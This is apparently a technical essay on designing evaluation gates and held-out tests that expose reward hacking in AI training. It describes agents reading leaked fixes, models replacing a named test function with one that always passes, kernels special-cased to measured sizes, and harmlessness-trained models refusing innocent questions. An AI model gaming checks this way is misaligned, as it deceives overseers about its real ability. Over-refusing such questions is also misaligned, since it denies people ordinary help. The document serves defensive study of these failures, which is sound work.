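One reason, unrelated to hacking, comes from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy depends only on whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, not on how far apart it scores them. If it gives almost the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write, the language model improves slowly. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with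 an inaccurate one.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its top scorers often failed to improve a language model that came from a different base model than their own.

Training also changes the answers that the grader scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical and science questions, with another model as the judge. They scored its answers to 300 held-out prompts in each subject twice, once with the training judge and once with a panel of three stronger judges. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. A gate that used the training judge to score answers to held-out prompts would have kept approving new versions of the model.

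Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments on medical answers gave credit that most of the panel would have refused. During training, when the judge began to give credit for a criterion, the whole panel rejected that credit 39% of the time at first and 65% by the end. The 10.3% covers all judgments, so it is not directly comparable, but the rise from 39% to 65% shows that a growing share of the apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes.

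Accuracy measured before training still distinguished a good judge from a poor one. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of judgments, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini on medical answers. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the panel rejected only 15–21% of the new credit it gave to medical answers, and that share did not trend upward. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B also kept improving on an outside health benchmark, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

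A measured agreement rate can be inflated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge of code quality that matched the human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it (12 cases), but matched the reference labels on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 (28 cases). It therefore matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. This looks like ordinary overfitting, which held-out labels can expose. However, people labelled only the original 15 cases, and another model, tuned to agree with them, labelled the rest, so part of the gap may come from that model's labels.

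Wahi also reports a failure that new cases would not expose. A program that rewrote an agent's instructions found that a judge favoured certain legal vocabulary, so it made the agent begin every explanation with those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects in contracts. The agent could use the same opening on any contract, so its pass rate would probably have risen by a similar amount on new ones.

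### A second grader with different errors

Suppose two graders score the same answer, with errors e₁ and e₂. The difference between their scores is

g₁ − g₂ = (v + e₁) − (v + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

Subtracting one grader's score from the other's cancels out the true value, so a growing gap means that at least one grader's error is changing. But if both make the same error, the gap is zero however large the error is. A second grader is useful only if it rejects the wrong answers that the first one accepts, and its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it does.

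In a hypothetical example, the current version of a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. A candidate answers only 60 correctly but adds invented citations to every answer. The gate's grader accepts any answer with a citation. Grader B does too, but it marks answers without citations perfectly. Grader C is less accurate on those, since it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not they have citations.

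| Version | Truly correct | Gate's grader | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Candidate | 60 | 100 | 100 | 62 |

Only grader C's scores show that the candidate is worse, even though grader C makes 13 mistakes on the current version's answers and grader B makes none.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a real disagreement of this kind. Language models trained to be harmless had begun to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a reward model not used in training penalised them.

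A judge from another company or model family is not necessarily independent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one from a different family every 20 steps, but cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth. In Mahmoud's experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both gave full credit when an answer included only one of two required elements. A three-member panel defined what counted as a mistake, so these figures omit any errors that all three members shared with the training judges.

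Training and testing can also share a rubric, and replacing the judge does not help if that rubric leaves out what went wrong. Even when the model was trained with the better judge, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Graders that work differently are more likely to make different errors. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that the tests for 14 of 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, accepted a wrong solution. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and a model-based judge that read the tests rated ten of the tasks as repaired. But when Rajan ran the tests on the known correct solutions, 65 of 105 failed. Without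 those faulty tests, only three tasks counted as repaired. The writing model then tried again, with each new test first run on the correct solution, and the number rose to nine. The judge had identified what the original extra tests were meant to check but had not detected that some of them did not run.

Sometimes a simple change can make a second grader independent of the first. In some coding environments, the system runs a model's program and then calls a test function by name. If the program can define a function with that name, the model can replace the real tests with one that always passes. The same trick works on every new problem in that environment, so held-out problems graded by calling that function will also pass. Running the full tests where the program can't alter them exposes the failure, even if they are no more thorough than the originals.

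### When a better grader is costly or unavailable

Developers could train with a better grader if they had one, but often they can't afford to. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that adding a reward model or AI judge to training takes extra memory and computation. Mahmoud and colleagues cite cost as one reason developers keep using weak judges.

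A grader that is impractical to run on every training answer may still be practical for a sample. If a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly contain several of them, and the estimated error rate will have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Moya and colleagues also used such checks during training. When they supplied the true label for every accepted answer in the digit task, 97.2% of the final model's answers to test prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when they supplied it for only a quarter of them. The task was artificial and the labels were perfect, so real audits will probably do less well.

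Some useful checks take few resources. Rajan's search for wrong solutions that pass the tests cost about $6 in model fees for the SWE-bench sample. Renaming the trains in Helff's experiment requires no stronger model. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. The share that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones was a good predictor of where wrong programs would later earn reward (rank correlation 0.80).

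Which errors are fixed also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many tasks.

The objection is strongest when nobody has a more reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed. Developers in that position still need people, experiments or real-world outcomes to supply the remaining labels. Without those labels, a higher held-out score shows only that the grader rates the new answers higher.

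## Designing splits that expose a shortcut

A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut scores lower on the held-out examples than it did in training. The held-out set therefore has to differ from the training set in where the examples come from, how the shortcut's cue relates to the right answer, or who grades the answers. Ecologists have worked mostly on where examples come from, and two of their rules also apply to AI.

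One rule is to hold out whole groups of examples that depend on each other. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how easily a developer can choose the wrong grouping when building a program that recognises songs in concert recordings. Each row of the data held a pair of performances, and no pair was in both the training and test sets. But performance A could be paired with B in training and with C in the test. Keeping every copy of a performance on one side of the split solves that problem. Songs from one concert also share a venue, a crowd and a sound mix, so showing that the program works at new concerts requires holding out whole concerts.

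The separation also has to be wide enough. In simulated landscapes, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* got the best error estimates when the centre of the test area was 25–41% of the map's width from the training data. The outcome was autocorrelated over about 25% of the width. Even with the best arrangements, the estimates fell within the normal range of true errors in only about 60% of runs, compared with 2% for random folds.

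The other rule is to match the split to the intended use. An assistant that will keep working on the same ten code repositories (projects stored with their history) can legitimately learn their conventions, so its holdout should contain later tasks from those ten. An assistant meant for new customers should instead be tested on repositories it has never seen.

An ecologist can measure the kilometres between sites and match them to the distances on the final map, but AI tasks have no comparable measure of distance. Two coding tasks from different repositories may come from one template, while two from the same repository may have little in common, so the developer has to guess which grouping matters. An AI agent may also search for shortcuts. In a gated loop, it makes hundreds of attempts to pass the tests and can sometimes access them, whereas a forest model usually gets no such repeated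 attempts at the test sites and cannot edit the tree inventory. Developers therefore need to try to exploit the test themselves before they trust it.

### Step 1: List the possible shortcuts

A *shortcut-only baseline* is a model that receives only a suspected cue. Examples are Ploton's coordinates-only model and the classifier that read a hypothesis without its premise. The developer trains the baseline on the training set and scores it on the proposed holdout. A score well above chance shows that the holdout rewards the cue. For coding tasks, the baseline might receive the repository's name and file list but not the bug description. Baselines take little work, but each one tests only a cue that someone already suspects.

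Agents can look for others. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on two large language models, describes such a search. In repair tasks, agents had obtained published fixes, for example by installing a newer release of the package they were supposed to repair and reading the corrected code. Xiaomi's researchers responded as follows:

1. They cleaned each environment, the workspace in which an agent attempts a task. They deleted build logs, leftover patches and later versions of the code, and restricted network access.
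2. They gave a "hack agent" examples of earlier exploits and told it to look for those and for new ones.
3. They closed the leaks it found and ran it again, until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.
4. During training, they regularly audited the agents' work. When a grading agent confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked answer, it set the reward to zero.

The hack agent found many hacks that the researchers had not seen in training and had missed in their cleaning, and it kept finding more in later rounds. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run, though the true rate would be higher if the auditors missed any. The problem extends beyond one company's environments. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used an automated auditor on ten popular agent benchmarks and found that simple exploits worked on nearly all of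 them.

Developers can also include a case that an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi describes a set of 47 contract-analysis cases that contained one by accident. Agents that could read files left over from earlier evaluations passed all 47, including that one, which exposed the shortcut. In a clean workspace without tools, the same skill scored 68.1%.

### Step 2: Choose a test for each shortcut

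The right test depends on what the training and held-out examples share.

| What they share | Test that removes it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Units, such as users, near-copies or templates | Hold out whole entities, sources, templates or periods | Cues that work in every group |
| An association between cue and answer | Add a counter-shortcut set, in which the cue points to the wrong answer | Cues that nobody included |
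| A grader | Score the answers with a grader that makes different errors | Errors that both graders make |

Developers who block by group also need to trace the files derived from each group. If test recordings help set a threshold or normalise a feature, the resulting file carries information from the test set. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files after two failures, one of them a leaky split. An integrity check had passed earlier because it compared a recorded value with one recalculated from a cached file, and both values came from the same contaminated computation.

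The group can also be a *harness*, the program that gives a coding agent's model its instructions and tools. Xiaomi's researchers trained a model in four simple harnesses and tested it in three others. Its average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, which is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on the training harnesses. But all the harnesses ran the same benchmark, so the comparison could not have exposed a shortcut in the benchmark's tests.

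To build a counter-shortcut set, the developer changes the cue and keeps the rest of the task the same, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. The set should include matching cases in which the cue is right. Otherwise, a model could score 100% by always doing the opposite of what the cue suggests. The two halves need separate scores, because their average can hide a large difference. About 400 independent cases in each half would measure each score to within five percentage points.

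To check a shared grader, Xiaomi's researchers had a coding agent attempt each task four times before training. An auditing agent then read the task, the tests and the attempts, worked out what a correct solution required, and judged each attempt itself. The researchers used disagreements between the auditor and the tests to find tasks to re-examine. The tests might be incomplete if they passed a solution the auditor rejected, or too strict if they failed one it approved. This method cannot reveal errors that the auditor and the tests share.

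### Probes that a model cannot anticipate

A *probe* is a held-out setting that the developer uses to check whether an improvement carries over. Gallego draws up rules for probes from the GPU-kernel experiments, four of which concern the choice of probe and how to score it:

- **Keep it undisclosed.** Developers should search the task description for any mention of the held-out setting, because a model may write a special branch for it.
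- **Make it hard to enumerate.** If the probe comes from a short public list, such as the standard widths of a hash function, a model can write a special branch for every item.
- **Place it off the usual grid.** Two probes caught specialised kernels because their grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two. The models had written fast branches for sizes such as 256 and 1,024.
- **Score the metric itself.** The nine kernels that were fast only in the measured case all gave correct answers on the probe, but eight ran slower there than the starting kernel. A probe that checked only correctness would have passed them all.

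Gallego proves a bound that supports the rule about enumeration. For programs that gain by recognising particular settings, the expected inflation has an upper limit proportional to √(μ/N), where μ is the probability of the most likely setting and *N* is the number of settings in the evaluation pool. A program with four branches always covers a probe chosen from four standard widths, but a program with ten branches covers the probe only 0.1% of the time if the developer draws it from 10,000 equally likely sizes. The task description must still require the program to handle those sizes, or the test is unfair.

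Gallego also recommends searching the code for branches that test configuration values. This quick search would have flagged every kernel that used an explicit branch, but it would have missed the multiplication routine that overfilled the chip's fastest memory and a kernel that failed because one constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. Faults like these show up only when the code runs on a suitable probe.

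### Step 3: Compare random and blocked scores

If a model relies on information from neighbouring examples, its error should rise when the developer holds out whole groups. Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, measures this rise and calls it the "neighbor-reliance gap". The study's four models predict the share of households that did not mail back their 2010 census forms in 71,076 US census tracts (small neighbourhood areas). Ordinary regression uses only a tract's own characteristics. The other three models also use information from neighbouring tracts. The spatial error model uses their unexplained differences, the Durbin error model adds their characteristics, and the Durbin model uses their characteristics and response rates. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

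| Model | Random folds | Blocked folds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 4.96 | 5.16 | 0.20 |
| Spatial error model | 3.92 | 5.05 | 1.12 |
| Durbin error model | 3.90 | 5.09 | 1.19 |
| Durbin model | 4.08 | 5.12 | 1.04 |

The spatial error model's error is 21% lower than ordinary regression's with random folds, but 2% lower with blocked folds. The Durbin model had the best fit of all the models to the full dataset by a standard measure, but it was the weakest of the three spatial models on withheld regions. Ben-David recommends reporting both the random-fold and blocked-fold scores, because the spatial models are useful for estimating values for tracts whose neighbours have been observed.

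For a gate, the change in the gap matters more than the gap itself. Let *R* and *B* be a model's errors on random and blocked splits, with subscript 0 for the current version and 1 for the candidate. Then

(B₁ − R₁) − (B₀ − R₀) = (R₀ − R₁) − (B₀ − B₁).

The right-hand side is the gain on the random split minus the gain on the blocked split. If blocked examples are harder by the same amount for both versions, the extra difficulty cancels out, leaving the part of the improvement that disappears in new groups. For the spatial error model, that part is 0.92 points of a 1.03-point gain.

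A small gap is normal. In the *BAITBENCH* tasks with a numerical target, Prasad and colleagues found that 72% of the submissions that the judges did not call hacks did worse on the unseen test than on the public one, though typically by far less than the hacks did. A large gap doesn't prove that a candidate used a shortcut, because the candidate may have learned something true only of familiar groups. The developer still has to find the cause, for example by checking whether a baseline that uses only the shortcut loses its score in the same places.

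### Step 4: Set the acceptance rule

The developer should write the rule before seeing any results. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, gives a small working example. The agent's gate scored a candidate at 0.944 on familiar tasks, against 0.927 for the current version, and both scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The gate rejected the candidate because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5. The held-out tasks could have revealed a loss but not a gain, because the current version already had a perfect score.

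A rule aimed at shortcuts could require a reliable gain on the blocked set, no loss beyond a fixed margin on the counter-shortcut set, and a gain under the second grader. The random score would then serve only for diagnosis.

If users will bring both familiar and new groups, the rule should weight the score change on each by its expected share of the work. A candidate that gains 6 points on familiar repositories and loses 2 on new ones is worth accepting if more than a quarter of its work will be in familiar repositories.

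To decide whether a gain is reliable, the developer should compare both versions on the same tasks and work with the difference on each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the gain in precision. By that formula, pairing halves the variance if the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The calculation must also allow for groups of related tasks. If dᵢ is the difference on task *i* and d̄ the average over *n* tasks, the clustered standard error is

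SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [Σ over tasks in the group of (dᵢ − d̄)]² ).

When a change helps or hurts a whole repository, the deviations within it add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1 to 3.05 times the ordinary ones on three benchmarks. The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs paired and clustered comparisons.

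### A gate with 400 coding tasks

Suppose a gate uses 400 coding tasks, 20 from each of 20 held-out repositories, and scores each task by the share of its tests that the program passes. Let the differences in task scores between the candidate and current versions have a standard deviation of one third, as in Miller's example. Let ρ, their correlation within a repository, be 0.3, meaning that 30% of their variance lies between repositories.

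The *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for groups of *m* examples, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here it is

1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7,

so the 400 tasks carry about as much information as 400/6.7, or 60, independent ones. Miller's formula for the smallest gain that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

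δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the effective number of tasks.

| | If the tasks were independent | Allowing for repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tasks | 400 | 60 |
| Standard error of the gain | 1.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Observed gain needed to accept | 3.3 points | 8.5 points |
| True gain detected 80% of the time | 4.7 points | 12.1 points |

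With only 20 repositories, the normal distribution slightly understates the uncertainty. Using the *t* distribution instead, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does, raises the last figure to 12.7 points.

A gate that wrongly treats the tasks as independent will accept any observed gain above 3.3 points. Since the true standard error is 4.3 points, a candidate that is no better than the current version has a 22% chance of passing instead of the intended 2.5%. If ten such candidates have independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail a self-improvement run.

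Adding tasks from the same 20 repositories hardly helps, because the effective number of tasks cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Drawing the 400 tasks from 100 repositories would raise it to 211 and reduce the smallest detectable gain to 6.4 points.

The result depends heavily on ρ, which must be calculated on the differences between versions, not on their raw scores. If a repository is hard for both versions, that difficulty cancels out. With ρ at 0.05, the original 400 tasks would count as 205 independent tasks, and the gate could detect a gain of 6.5 points. A shortcut that works in only some repositories raises ρ, because it increases many scores there and none elsewhere. The design effect is only an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out for test prompts written from shared templates.

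Real coding benchmarks can have even fewer groups. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) checked its results by resampling whole repositories, but one of its two datasets, based on SWE-bench Verified, had about 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two set-ups of a coding agent on 11 repositories from the same benchmark. One set-up solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks, with a 95% interval of 9.6 to 20.1 after allowing for repositories. But it led in only six repositories and tied in the other five, and a test that counted each repository once fell just short of significance (p = 0.06, adjusted for several comparisons).

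### Step 5: Keep one set out of every decision

The developer uses the blocked set to make decisions, so it becomes a validation set. The developer then needs another set, also split by group, for one final measurement. Meiklejohn freezes the candidate and the scoring rules before opening such a set, hides the labels until scoring, and keeps a permanent record of which version used it.

People and agents can carry information across the split without copying a file. A developer who reads the errors on the final test set, adds a feature in response and tests again has turned that set into another validation set. Meiklejohn treats the set as compromised only for versions that inherit a decision made this way, so the same recordings can still be used to test an unrelated question.

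Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, but an earlier version beat the final one on two. Switching to that version because of these scores would turn the benchmarks into validation sets, and the researchers would need new benchmarks for an unbiased result.

### Which steps researchers have tested in AI

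Xiaomi used the hack agent and the audits in large-scale training, which shows that they are practical. The company also used cleaning, restrictions on network access and examples of corrected behaviour, so the separate effects of the agent and the audits are unknown. *BAITBENCH* provides direct evidence that new entities and fresh rows expose shared units, although its designers planted the shortcuts. Gallego tested the effect of disclosure with paired runs, but the advice to place probes off the grid is based on a few kernels on one type of chip.

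The random-to-blocked comparison comes mainly from geography and ecology. The design effect comes from survey research, and Miller's measurements show that grouping matters in language-model tests too. Miller did not test whether a gate that accounts for grouping accepts fewer shortcuts. None of these studies ran all five steps together, so the complete procedure is an inference from its parts.

### Where the procedure fails

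*Unknown shortcuts.* No list of shortcuts is complete, and a hack agent that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Random audits of accepted answers give a rough upper limit on the rate of remaining hacks. If auditors check 300 answers and find no hacks, the true rate is probably below 1%, but only for hacks they would recognise. Meiklejohn describes a rule for finding improvised passages that labelled several minutes of composed music as improvisation. No split would reveal this error, because the rule would have done the same on a perfectly isolated test set.

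When a cue works equally well in every repository, random and blocked splits give the same score, which looks reassuring even though the shortcut is still there. A shortcut-only baseline can reveal the cue if somebody suspects it, but the developer then has to create or collect cases in which the cue fails.

The stricter gate can reject good candidates. In the 400-task example, it would accept a candidate with a true gain of 5 points only about 21% of the time. A developer could instead reject a candidate only if its observed gain on the blocked set is negative. The candidate with the 5-point gain would then pass 88% of the time, and one with a shortcut that lowers the score there by 10 points would pass 1% of the time. But half of the candidates that make no difference would also pass, so this rule works only alongside another test that requires a real gain.

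Reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable, and blocking makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer independent units. Gallego's formula for the margin of error after feedback assumes independent cases. With 400 of them, ten one-bit answers and a 5% risk of error, a score between 0 and 100 has a guaranteed margin of about 12 points. If the independent units are 20 repositories, each represented by its average score, the margin is about 52 points. These are worst-case margins, and most searches will do less damage. Still, a developer who plans hundreds of rounds needs new repositories, because more tasks from the old ones are a poor substitute.
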